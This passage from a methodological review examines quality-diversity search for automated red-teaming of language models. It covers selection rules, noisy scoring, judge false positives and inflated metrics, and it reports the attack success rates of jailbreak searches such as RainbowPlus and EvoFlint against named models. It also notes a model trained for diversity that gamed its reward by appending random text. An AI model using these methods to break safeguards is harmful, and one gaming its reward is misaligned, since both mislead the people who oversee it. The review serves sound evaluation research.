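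Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest that a filter may stop the search from getting stuck around poor early solutions, but wastes effort if those solutions are good, because it forces the search away from them. Starting from the best of many independent attempts helped more consistently than filtering. When choosing that starting set, a very loose similarity limit of 0.98, which removed little more than near-identical copies, sometimes did better than no filter. Stricter limits let in too many weak solutions.

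These filters compare each new solution only with the current population, which the search prunes when it is full. The search can therefore rediscover a solution it dropped earlier without the filters detecting the repeat. The tasks also have a different goal from a search for many behaviours. Route planning, for example, aims to find the single shortest route, and refining a familiar solution may be the best way to do that. A team collecting different kinds of error may reasonably accept a slightly lower top score to get more variety.

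Rainbow Teaming reports the same trade-off. Removing its filter raised the attack success rate but made the prompts more alike. This similarity was measured only in the prompts' wording, so it does not show how many distinct behaviours the filter preserved.

### Rejecting known defects before running the test

In software testing, engineers can trace crashes to their causes, so it is easier to count how often a search finds the same bug. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, looked for bugs in compilers that turn neural networks into machine code. A common way to find such bugs is fuzzing, which generates many test programs to see which ones make the compiler fail.

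They first ran an existing fuzzer called NeuRI, which deliberately varies the programs it generates. Over 10,000 programs for each of three compilers, it produced 127, 49 and 276 crash reports, which came from only four, three and two defects. To measure this redundancy, Feng and colleagues calculate the probability that two randomly chosen reports have the same cause. If defect *d* has $b_d$ reports and there are *B* reports in total, the probability is

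$$C=\frac{\sum_d b_d(b_d-1)}{B(B-1)}$$

For the compiler TVM, the four defects had 82, 23, 19 and 3 reports, so *C* was 7,496/16,002, or about 47%. For the other two compilers, it was 68% and 97%. Varied programs had repeatedly led to the same few defects. The same measure would work for a language model search if someone could group the outputs by behaviour.

Feng and colleagues then built their own fuzzer, Reprise, which tries to avoid known defects while writing a test program, before compiling or running it. For each defect, someone writes a pattern that describes the operations and data needed to trigger it. Reprise builds a program one operation at a time. If a new operation would complete a known pattern, Reprise replaces only that operation. After a fixed number of unsuccessful replacements, it accepts the operation anyway to avoid getting stuck.

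Adding patterns to the fuzzer cut crash reports over 10,000 programs from 254 to 25 on TVM and from 594 to 37 on PyTorch Inductor. These figures come from one run per setting, and the patterns were tested on the same defects they came from. In separate timed runs, Reprise reached about the same parts of the compilers' code but ran 1.0% to 17.9% fewer tests.

Some patterns worked much better than others. On TVM, the patterns for the most common defect removed all 216 of its reports. With all the patterns active, 25 of the second defect's 36 reports remained, even though four patterns targeted it. A third defect, which had two reports in the original run, disappeared. This may have been chance, because a defect that rare would be missing from about 13.5% of runs of this length. But the third defect resembled the second, so the patterns may have blocked it by mistake.

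Blocking known defects did not uncover additional ones in these comparisons. The number of distinct defects fell from three to one on TVM and stayed at three on PyTorch Inductor. Reprise found 25 previously unknown bugs overall, most during a month of fuzzing, but the comparisons do not show how many of those finds depended on the patterns.

This method would be difficult to copy for language models. Reprise can check exact conditions in a program's structure, yet writing each pattern still took a median of 30 minutes. With a question, you usually can't tell from its structure whether the answer will contain an invented reference. The team could train a classifier on questions it has already tried and skip those that seem likely to produce a known error. But some of the skipped questions would have produced something new, and the archive would have no record of the loss. Feng and colleagues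 reduce this risk by testing each pattern on programs that compile and run correctly, and tightening it if it matches any of them. The team could similarly send a small random sample of the skipped questions to the target model and count how many of the answers repeated known errors.

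## Should selection keep the best behaviours or the most different ones?

A search that can distinguish new answers from repeats still needs a rule for which to keep. Suppose the team has eight answers: four invented references with fitness values of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.70, two wrong dates at 0.55 and 0.50, an arithmetic slip at 0.40 and a misattributed quotation at 0.15. The rules range from strict elitism to keeping everything.

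| Rule | What it keeps of the eight |
|---|---|
| Best four overall | The four invented references |
| Best in each cell | One answer of each kind, at 0.95, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.15 |
| Best two in each cell | Two references, both dates, the slip and the quotation |
| Separate species | The top answers of each group that the search has formed by similarity |
| Local competition | Answers that outscore their nearest neighbours or lie far from them |
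| Every valid candidate | All eight |

Keeping the best overall makes sense if the team only wants the most confident errors, since every mutation then starts from a strong candidate. But it drops the wrong dates early, and on a deceptive problem like the hard maze, the highest-scoring candidates may be dead ends. Keeping the best in each cell preserves the quotation at 0.15 because it doesn't have to compete with the references. However, it discards the reference at 0.92, which may have a different cause from the one at 0.95, and which answer stays in a cell depends on a single score.

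### How luck misleads elitist selection

Relying on a single score is risky because the target model's answers vary. Suppose twenty questions compete for the wrong-date cell, and each of them really gets a wrong date 30% of the time. The team asks each question three times and uses the share of wrong dates as its fitness. One question scores three out of three with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is

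$$1-(1-0.3^3)^{20}\approx 0.42$$

That question now has a fitness of 1, although its real success rate is 0.3. Since nothing can score higher than 1, MAP-Elites will never replace it. A later question that gets a wrong date 90% of the time can at best tie, so the search discards it. The problem can occur without a perfect score, since the highest of the twenty scores is about 0.80 on average.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in a simple elitist search. Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification and maths tasks. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang then scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. When the program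 reused the same 16 questions throughout, the final instruction's score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

A lucky score also makes an instruction harder to replace, because every new candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their measurements fit the idea, but they did not isolate its effect. They also found that most rewrites after the first made the instruction worse, so an instruction that stays unchanged is not necessarily locked in.

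*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports a similar effect in a search that evolved arrangements of small language models for writing code. Scores fell by 5–7% when the researchers averaged five runs instead of relying on one. The best arrangement after re-testing did not come from the run with the highest score during the search.

An archive repeats this selection in every cell, so a grid of 100 cells can hold 100 candidates that scored well by chance, and the QD-score sums their inflated scores. Chance can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. Suppose a question usually leads the model to invent a reference, but one time in ten leads it to misattribute a quotation. If the model misattributes a quotation when the search evaluates the question, and the cell for that behaviour is empty, the search stores the question there. Coverage rises, but anyone who asks the question again will probably get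 an invented reference.

### Testing candidates more than once

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, restate the goal of the search for such cases. They treat both the fitness *f* and the descriptor *d* of a candidate as distributions, and ask for the archive *A* that maximises the sum of expected fitness:

$$\max_{A}\sum_{i\in A}\mathbb{E}[f_i]\qquad\text{with }\ \mathbb{E}[d_i]\in\text{cell}_i$$

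Each candidate belongs in the cell that matches its average descriptor over repeated evaluations, rather than the cell from a single evaluation. Averaging works for numbers such as a robot's position. Kinds of error can't be averaged, so the team would have to use the most frequent label instead.

Flageat and Cully compare several ways of approaching this goal, all of which cost something.

| Method | What the search does | Main drawback |
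|---|---|---|
| Fixed re-sampling | Evaluates every candidate the same number of times and averages the results | Spends as much on hopeless candidates as on promising ones |
| Adaptive sampling | Tests a newcomer as often as the elite it challenges, and re-tests the elite at each challenge | Must make many decisions in sequence, which is slow |
| Archive sampling | Re-tests everything in the archive each generation and rebuilds the archive from the results | Adds a full round of evaluations per generation |
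| Deep-Grid | Stores several candidates per cell and lets a newcomer replace any of them, whatever their scores | Struggles to settle on the best candidates |

Adaptive sampling also moves an elite to another cell if repeated tests show that it belongs there, and drops it if its behaviour is too inconsistent. Each cell keeps reserve candidates to replace an elite that is moved or dropped. Deep-Grid doesn't need to test the same candidate repeatedly. It assumes that a candidate which behaves consistently will have offspring that land in the same cell, so consistent lineages gradually replace less consistent ones.

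The team could ask each of its twenty questions thirty times instead of three. The highest score would then average about 0.46 instead of 0.80, but calls to the target model would rise from 60 to 600. Re-testing only the winner takes far less compute. If a question with a real success rate of 30% has scored three out of three, ten more tests will lower its score, on average, to six out of thirteen, which is also 0.46.

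A candidate's score depends on which tasks it was tested on as well as how many. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) studied searches that save money by scoring each candidate on only some of the available tasks. Plain averages ranked the candidates about as well as scores adjusted to a common scale by a statistical model. But they were substantially worse for choosing which ten candidates to keep, because one candidate may have had easier tasks than another.

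The evidence that extra testing finds better candidates is weaker than the evidence that it makes scores more accurate. Flageat and Cully cite earlier work in which fixed re-sampling greatly improved MAP-Elites, and their own experiments show plain MAP-Elites doing poorly under uncertainty, but these are mostly robot simulations. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules with language models. One picked a winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half, and others used statistical tests or estimates of how often rewrites help. None beat simple keep-if-better selection over whole runs. Using more questions improved the final result on one classification task but not on the maths task. Strict rules block some real improvements along with the lucky ones, which may be why they helped so little. Hu and Tang's loops store a single instruction, so their results do not show how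 stricter rules would work across a whole archive.

Fresh tests correct the reported scores. Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The equivalent for archives is Flageat and Cully's "corrected archive". After the search, they re-test every elite, sort the elites into a new archive by their typical results, and calculate coverage and QD-score from that. They use 512 tests per elite, which is practical with a fast simulator but usually not with a language model. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) contrasts the corrected archive with the original "illusory" one, and presents a procedure that alters the stored solutions to make them behave more consistently.

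With language models, a correction of this kind can remove a rare but important behaviour from the archive. If a question gets dangerous medical advice one time in ten, a user may receive that advice, but a corrected archive would move the question to the cell of its usual, harmless answer. The team would do better to keep the entry and record the rate next to it. An entry may instead be in the wrong cell because the judge made a mistake. Scoring the same answer several times can reveal this, unless the judge makes the same mistake every time.

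### Several prompts in each cell

Storing more than one candidate per cell also limits the damage from one lucky score. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changes Rainbow Teaming so that each cell keeps every prompt with a fitness above 0.6, again measured by a safety classifier. A prompt that got in by luck no longer keeps a better one out. The search also generates 20 candidates in each iteration, filters out those with similar wording, and scores the rest independently instead of comparing each response with the stored elite's.

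Dang and colleagues ran both systems for 1,000 iterations from six sets of starting prompts. The table gives the average attack success rate over the six sets, as judged by a larger classifier than the one used in the search. Rainbow Teaming stores 100 prompts, one per cell.

| Target model | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, all prompts | RainbowPlus, median prompt per cell | RainbowPlus, best prompt per cell | Prompts stored by RainbowPlus |
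|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 71.3% | 73.9% | 86.4% | 8,100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.9% | 76.9% | 75.4% | 85.7% | 7,165 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 81.6% | 81.7% | 91.7% | 6,370 |
| Ministral 8B | 59.1% | 88.1% | 92.3% | 96.2% | 10,418 |

Reducing RainbowPlus's archive to the best prompt in each cell raises the success rate by 8 to 15 points. That gain comes from discarding weaker prompts, so the full archive's lower rate doesn't mean the search was worse. RainbowPlus's large lead over Rainbow Teaming is harder to explain, because RainbowPlus changed the archive, the scoring and the number of candidates per iteration all at once, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

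The prompt counts also overstate how much variety the method found. Dang and colleagues measured diversity as 1 minus self-BLEU, which rises as the prompts share fewer words, and both systems scored 0.84 against Ministral. But the calculation was too slow for thousands of prompts, so for RainbowPlus they scored only the version with one prompt per cell. The comparison is therefore between two collections of similar size, and the other ten thousand prompts have no diversity score. The average cell holds about a hundred prompts, and many of them could be rewordings of each other.

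An absolute threshold can also keep a candidate out of an empty cell, a problem that MAP-Elites had avoided. A threshold of 0.6 would keep only the four references from the team's eight answers. It would exclude the best wrong date, at 0.55, from its empty cell, and the search would lose it as a parent. A cap on the number of candidates per cell, such as the best five, would keep it. Easy cells with hundreds of entries will also supply most of the parents, unless the search first chooses a cell and then a candidate inside it, as Deep-Grid does.

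### Separate species

In speciation, the search groups candidates into species by similarity instead of using a fixed list of categories. Each species keeps its own best members, and parents mostly come from the same species, so weak groups have time to develop. This is meant to let the search discover kinds of behaviour that nobody had listed.

*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) adds species to an existing evolutionary search for prompts that make a model produce toxic text. The fittest member of each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if it is close enough, and otherwise goes into a reserve pool from which new species can form. Distance depends mainly on the prompts, with 70% of the weight on their embeddings and 30% on the toxicity profile of the responses. Each species holds at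 most 25 prompts. If its members have served as parents for seven generations without progress, the search stops choosing parents from it.

In five runs of each version, the search with species reached a peak toxicity of about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 without species. (One sentence of the paper gives a maximum of 1.0, which conflicts with its other figures.) The median of the ten most toxic results was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. Species made almost no difference to less extreme results, with 95th percentiles of 0.30 and 0.31. The search with species also produced prompts on more topics, so in these runs greater diversity came with a higher peak toxicity.

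That advantage did not appear in a second comparison. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), Shelar and Desell gave the search with species, the search without them and RainbowPlus about 1,000 evaluations each, in seven runs per method. The version with species now had the lowest median peak score, although the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Its best score so far, added up over the whole run, was significantly lower than that of either other method, meaning it took longer to find highly toxic responses. The first study had matched the two searches by number of generations, so they may not have tried the same number of prompts, which could explain the change. With so few runs, chance could also explain it. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that in a more extreme case, comparisons based on single runs, search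 strategies can be ranked in the wrong order.

Shelar and Desell measured the diversity of the 50 most toxic prompts from each run in two ways, and the measures disagreed. RainbowPlus had the greatest mean distance between prompts, but the search with species had more clusters. The cluster count is a strange measure of variety, because a cluster needs at least three prompts that lie close together. Fifty completely different prompts would form no clusters, whereas ten groups of five near-copies would form ten. A higher count may therefore reflect more repetition rather than more variety.

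The third study, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), tested four ways of forming species by combining two measures of similarity with two grouping rules. Each version had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations. One measure compared embeddings, and the other asked a language model whether each prompt logically implied the other. The first grouping rule compared a prompt with the leader of each species, as before. The second, incremental DBSCAN, linked prompts that had enough close neighbours and put everything connected by such links into one species.

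| Version | Median fitness of the top 50 prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leaders | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings, links | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication, leaders | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication, links | 0.80 | 2 |
| No species | 0.60 | – |

These medians give no sign that species lower the top scores, but they don't establish a gain either. For both similarity measures, Shelar and Desell's 95% interval for the difference between the two grouping rules includes zero.

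In the version with two species, nearly all the grouped prompts were in a single species, and four of the ten runs had only one. The implication measure produced many chains of links in which A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. In an earlier test on 3,139 stored prompts, 81% of the prompts grouped this way were in a species that did not match their topic, compared with under 2% when the links came from embeddings. Yet this version tied for the highest fitness, so high scores in this experiment evidently did not depend on the separate species found in the other versions.

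Species did not reliably keep the best prompts varied either. The diversity of the top 50 fell during the search in every version. Where the species followed topics, the strong prompts covered more topics. Among the species and ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9, the version with embeddings and links had 21 species covering 20 topics. The version with implication and links had 70 ungrouped prompts covering seven topics, and about half of those prompts descended from one starting prompt. A team using species would have to check what is in them, because the number of species does not show how varied the prompts are.

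### Novelty and local competition inside a cell

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) searches for plans for whole adversarial conversations. Its archive has six fixed risk categories. Within each category it uses novelty search with local competition, which is more flexible and doesn't need a second list of categories. The search finds a plan's nearest neighbours by comparing embeddings of the plans' descriptions, and ranks the plan against them on two measures of fitness: the share of trials that end in a policy violation, and the most severe response in any turn of any trial.

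A new plan enters the archive unless a stored plan dominates it, which means being at least as good on both novelty and local rank and better on one of them. Suppose a category holds plan P, which has a novelty of 0.6 and beats two of its five neighbours, and plan Q, which has a novelty of 0.3 and beats all five. (Counting wins simplifies the actual ranking.)

| New plan | Novelty | Neighbours beaten | Result |
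|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 4 of 5 | Enters, because P has fewer wins and Q is less novel |
| S | 0.2 | 3 of 5 | Stays out, because Q is better on both |
| T | 0.9 | 0 of 5 | Enters, because no stored plan is as novel |

An advantage of this rule is that it keeps S out even if S has high fitness by general standards, since Q is stronger and less crowded. But the rule also admits T on novelty alone, which is a drawback. If the category grows beyond its capacity of 15, the search removes the plan with the worst combined rank, which might be T. In the run against GPT-4o, however, the final archive had only 39 plans, with 4 to 10 in each category. No category was full, so admission alone seems to have determined what the archive held.

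EvoFlint evaluates each plan in three trials, as in the wrong-date example, so a perfect success rate can easily be luck. The severity score depends even more on chance because it records only the worst turn. Qiao and colleagues chose it because a plan that fails all three trials but draws a partly unsafe response still gives the search something to build on, even though its success rate is zero.

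EvoFlint averaged a 72.1% attack success rate across four target models on a benchmark of 159 harmful behaviours. The strongest baseline, X-Teaming, which writes a new plan for each behaviour, averaged 44.0%.

| Target model | EvoFlint | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% |

The researchers stopped the comparison when X-Teaming had attempted only 94 of the 159 behaviours on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 155 on GPT-5.4, so those two rows do not cover the same cases. GPT-4o alone scored the responses, both during the search and in the final comparison.

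Qiao and colleagues attribute EvoFlint's lead to reusing and recombining stored plans. They may be right, but they did not run EvoFlint without its archive or with a simpler selection rule. The system also differs from X-Teaming in how it revises plans and in its shared memory of what has worked against the target, and either difference could account for much of the gain. They also ask whether the conversations are diverse in wording and structure, but they answer with a description of the archive and some examples instead of a measurement. The results show that EvoFlint finds effective attacks, but not whether local competition made the attacks more varied.

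### Keeping every valid candidate

A search can also store everything that works and be selective only when it chooses parents. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to search for programs that decide what information simulated players share in a discovery game. Every program that ran without errors entered the archive, whatever its score. The search then chose parents by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible fitness for each candidate at random and picks the candidate with the highest draw. This selects strong candidates most often but sometimes selects weaker ones.

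The best program from each of five runs outperformed the best standard method by 33% on average. Colas and colleagues did not test a stricter archive, so the result shows that full admission can work, but not how much it adds. Their conditions were also favourable, because each search had only 200 iterations and each program's fitness was the mean of 30 simulations, so luck had little effect on the scores.

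In a language model search, calls to the target model and judge cost far more than storing a few lines of text, so deleting candidates saves very little. If the team keeps them, it can re-test an answer that narrowly lost to an elite that scored well by luck, or re-sort all the answers when someone thinks of a new kind of error. But an archive that keeps everything fills up with whatever the mutator produces most often, so the search has to correct for this when it chooses parents.

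### Matching the rule to the purpose

The candidates a search keeps for breeding can differ from those the team reports at the end. A team looking for the worst case can search with cells or species and then rank all the candidates together. Diversity during the search helps when the route to the worst behaviour passes through weak candidates, as in the maze, but otherwise it may slow the search down, as it did in Shelar and Desell's second study. The final ranking should use new trials, because otherwise candidates that scored well by luck will fill the top of the list. If a single occurrence of a behaviour is serious enough to matter, the team should also report it separately, however rarely it recurs.

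For a varied test set, several prompts per cell work better than one, because a test with one example of each error depends too much on that example. A fixed number per cell is better than a threshold, which lets easy categories crowd out the rest. The team should also compare the target model's answers before choosing the final set, because prompts that get the same invented reference for the same reason all test the same thing.

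A map of behaviours needs at least one entry in every cell that can be filled, even if that entry is weak, so best-per-cell selection is a natural choice when the categories are known. When they aren't, species or local competition is more suitable, provided someone reads the groups and works out what they contain. In either case, the map should show how often each behaviour occurs. Testing 100 elites twenty times each takes 2,000 calls to the target model, which is few compared with the tens of thousands of prompts the search has already tried. A behaviour that occurs one time in ten still has about a 12% chance of not appearing in any of its twenty tests.

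## How can the search end up optimising the wrong thing?

Repeated tests expose candidates that scored well by luck, but they don't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time, or if the novelty score or the descriptor measures something other than what the team cares about. In those cases, the search can run as designed and still fill the archive with the wrong candidates.

### How false positives take over

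Suppose the team tries 1,000 questions, and 2% of the answers show the behaviour it wants. The judge catches 95% of these answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Answers | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Show the behaviour | 20 | 19 |
| Do not show it | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 |

Only 19 of the 68 flagged answers (28%) actually show the behaviour, even though the judge is right about 95% of all answers. The behaviour is so rare that even a small error rate on the other answers produces more false flags than correct ones.

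A search that keeps the highest scores can make this worse, because it picks its parents from the flagged answers, and 72% of those are mistakes. Suppose the team is looking for invented references, and the judge mistakes real but obscure references for invented ones. A rewritten question easily keeps its obscure subject, but the target model may not invent a reference the second time. If the judge flags 80% of the offspring of mistakes and 40% of the offspring of correctly flagged answers, the search moves towards the answers that the judge gets wrong most often, and the share of new flags that are correct falls from 28% to about 16%.

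An archive can also preserve the judge's mistakes. If the behaviour never occurs in some cell, fifty attempts there still have a 92% chance ($1-0.95^{50}$) of producing at least one false positive. No real example can replace it, so it stays as the elite and counts towards coverage. However, the judge's positive results become more reliable as the search finds the behaviour more often. If the search raised the true rate from 2% to 20%, 83% of the answers flagged by the same judge would be real examples.

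In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses to adversarial prompts that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper prints 78%, apparently because it swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. They would probably do better on ordinary outputs, since this set left out every response that the first judge had found harmless, but a search also keeps the responses that a judge has flagged.

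The paper also compares attack methods, one of which tries up to 10,000 variants of each request and keeps the response that the judge rates as most harmful. Against one target model, this method had the highest reported attack success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. Further optimisation didn't consistently raise human-rated harm for any of the attacks. It didn't consistently raise the judges' scores either, so this part of the evidence doesn't show that further optimisation makes attacks better at fooling a judge.

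*A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so adding a second judge may not fix the problem. If the two judges' errors were independent, about 88% of the answers flagged by both would be real. It helps more to collect several flagged examples of a behaviour before counting it as found. If 28% of flagged examples are real, three examples include at least one real one 63% of the time, and ten do so 96% of the time, again assuming independent errors. Keeping only the 41 behaviours that judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%, but this ignores whatever is hard to judge.

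The team should also have people read a random sample of elites, as human annotators did with the texts in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. To measure how much of an archive's score is illusory, Flageat and Cully re-test the elites and divide the drop in QD-score by the original QD-score. A fall from 2.05 to 1.64 is a loss of 20%. If the re-test used human ratings instead of the judge's, the loss would reflect the judge's consistent mistakes as well as lucky scores.

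### Fitness that rewards something else

A judge can label every response correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour if the test doesn't isolate the one the team wants. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a test for whether a model condones drunk driving. In the first version, users asked for permission to drive after drinking, so a model that would reassure users about anything scored high. The researchers rewrote the test so that a model scores only if it volunteers the behaviour, and a merely helpful answer scores zero. Only 20 of the 80 prompts are direct questions or adversarial. A search team can run a similar check by scoring an ordinary model, or deliberately bland answers, with its fitness function and confirming that the scores are near zero.

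Simple scoring rules can misjudge responses too. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) checks responses for common refusal phrases, and gives a fitness of 1 for compliance, 0.4 for an ambiguous response and 0 for a refusal. In a manual check of 50 responses, this rule misclassified about 12%, mostly by counting ambiguous redirections as refusals, and never counted a refusal as compliance. That is reassuring about ordinary responses, but the 50 were sampled at random, and responses that exploit the rule are more likely to be found among the elites. For example, an irrelevant answer with no refusal phrase might well be scored as compliance.

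Evolutionary search is good at finding gaps between a score and what it is meant to measure. *Gradient-Informed Quality Diversity for the Illumination of Discrete Spaces* (2023) used a variant of MAP-Elites to evolve images that match a written description, with a neural network scoring the match. Some evolved images scored higher than natural photographs that people would call a perfect match, so at that level a higher score no longer means a better image.

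### Novelty without a new behaviour

Garbled text tends to look novel, as the comparison of diversity measures suggested. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), which scored texts by how far their meaning was from the model's training data, checked how often they were garbled. The researchers read 50 unprompted texts from each of four small models and removed between 0% and 16% as incoherent. Removing them did not change the overall trends. Incoherent texts would do more damage in a search that keeps them as parents for new texts.

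Even when a model must answer correctly, it can earn a diversity reward by adding random text if the check covers only the answer. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) trained a model on school maths problems with one reward for the right answer and another for diversity. The model learned to give the right answer and then add random text. When the diversity reward was scaled by how closely the response resembled the question, the model switched to random text that was loosely related to the question. The problem did not occur when a reward model scored the whole response.

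Coherent text can also differ in trivial ways. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) changed how a model picks its next word, and the share of four-word sequences in its output that appear nowhere in its training data rose from 21.5% to 45.5%. The study found no change in the ideas, though it used only three prompts. A search that rewarded new word sequences would still have recorded a large gain.

Embeddings reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* tested its novelty measure by having a language model reword 300 solutions to maths problems while keeping every reasoning step. The average cosine similarity was 0.834 between a solution and its rewording, and 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. Subtracting these from 1 gives distances of 0.166 and 0.319, so rewording alone added about half as much novelty as a different solution did, although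 the paper concludes that rewording barely changes a solution's embedding.

*NoveltyBench* (2025) avoids distances by sorting responses into classes of roughly equivalent answers and counting the classes, so ten rewordings of one answer count once. A judge can also compare each candidate with its nearest neighbours in the archive, as in QD-Rec. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses this method to reject maths problems that differ from stored ones only in their numbers. Both remedies depend on a model that can recognise equivalence, so the team needs to test that model on human-labelled pairs.

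### Descriptors that follow the wording

Like Rainbow Teaming, the MAP-Elites study that scores responses by refusal phrases defines its cells by features of the prompt, including its length. Filling such an archive is useful for testing a filter on incoming prompts, but it provides little information about the range of the model's behaviour.

Embeddings have a similar weakness, since they may separate outputs by topic when the team wants to separate them by kind of error. To avoid this, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) rewards the search directly for reaching different categories of risk, which works if someone can list the categories in advance.

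The team can test any descriptor before the search by showing people pairs of answers, some from the same cell and some from different cells, and asking whether the model did the same thing in both. If people can't tell the two kinds of pair apart, coverage will be a poor measure of how many different behaviours the search finds.

### Raising the QD-score by redrawing the cells

Even with a sensible descriptor, the score depends on where the team draws the boundaries between cells. The eight answers from the comparison of selection rules fill four of the original six cells, and the best answer in each gives a QD-score of 0.95 + 0.55 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 2.05. If the three strongest invented references are to a book, an article and a court case, and the team splits that cell into three to match, all three answers count towards the score instead of only the best one.

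| Cells | Elites | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references in one cell | 0.95, 0.55, 0.40, 0.15 | 4/6 | 2.05 |
| Invented references in three cells | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.55, 0.40, 0.15 | 6/8 | 3.87 |

The QD-score has nearly doubled and coverage has risen from 67% to 75%, but the team still has the same eight answers. Splitting a cell that already holds several strong answers always raises the QD-score. The finer division may be justified, but it doesn't count as progress by the search.

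The rule for filling cells also affects coverage. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), a classifier assigns sounds to cells. When one sound could fill every cell that was empty or where it scored best, the search reached full coverage with its first candidate. When each sound could fill only one cell, coverage ended at 57.4%.

Normalisation can change the score too. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rescales each fitness value using a minimum and a maximum. If these come from the archive, adding a very weak solution lowers the minimum and so raises the rescaled fitness of most other elites. Fixing both limits before the search avoids this.

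The simplest safeguard when comparing methods is to sort all their results into one set of cells that is independent of all of them. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) does this because some of the methods it compares have no cells, and summing the fitness of everything they store could reward a cluster of similar, high-scoring solutions. The number of cells must also match. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses 512 cells for some tasks and 1,024 for another, so its coverage figures can be compared within a task but not between tasks.

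The same paper also reports the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different behaviours from the similarities between all pairs. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) replaces the QD-score with a sum over the whole descriptor space, in which each solution contributes to the area around it in proportion to its quality. Neither measure depends on how the space is divided into cells. But the user still has to choose how quickly similarity fades with distance, and a faster fade makes the same answers look more distinct, much as smaller cells do.

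### Prompts that no user would write

A strange prompt may reveal a real behaviour that doesn't matter to users. Searches drift towards strange prompts because most possible inputs are strange, and neither fitness nor novelty favours ordinary questions.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the model writing its adversarial prompts could raise diversity simply by adding arbitrary text. The researchers added a length penalty, partly because real people are more likely to come up with short, simple inputs. They multiplied the penalty by the rewards for success and diversity, so that a high score on one couldn't make up for failing another. Penalties for unreadable text are also common, but *GenBreak* (2025) had to add a separate rule because its detector missed some unreadable prompts.

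A short, readable prompt may still be one that nobody would send. A better check is to compare the search's prompts with a sample of real ones, or to reword each successful prompt as an ordinary user might put it and see whether the behaviour persists. Some purposes don't require realistic prompts. For example, a team defending against determined attackers should keep the strange ones, because attackers will use them.

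### When two attack success rates measure different things

A success rate depends on what counts as one success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study that reported a rate of 0.89 for its own attack method and 0.31 for an older one. The study drew 392 responses to each harmful request for its own method, had a scoring model pick the most promising, and counted a success if that one was harmful. It drew only one response for the older method. A request that works 1% of the time on a single attempt would work at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. The two rates measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show which method is better.

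Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, drew 50 responses to each with very random sampling, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, and many of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate. Any search that reports its best result from many attempts should first beat plain resampling with the same number of calls. This includes searches that build archives, since every elite is the best of many attempts.

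Judge errors can also create a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

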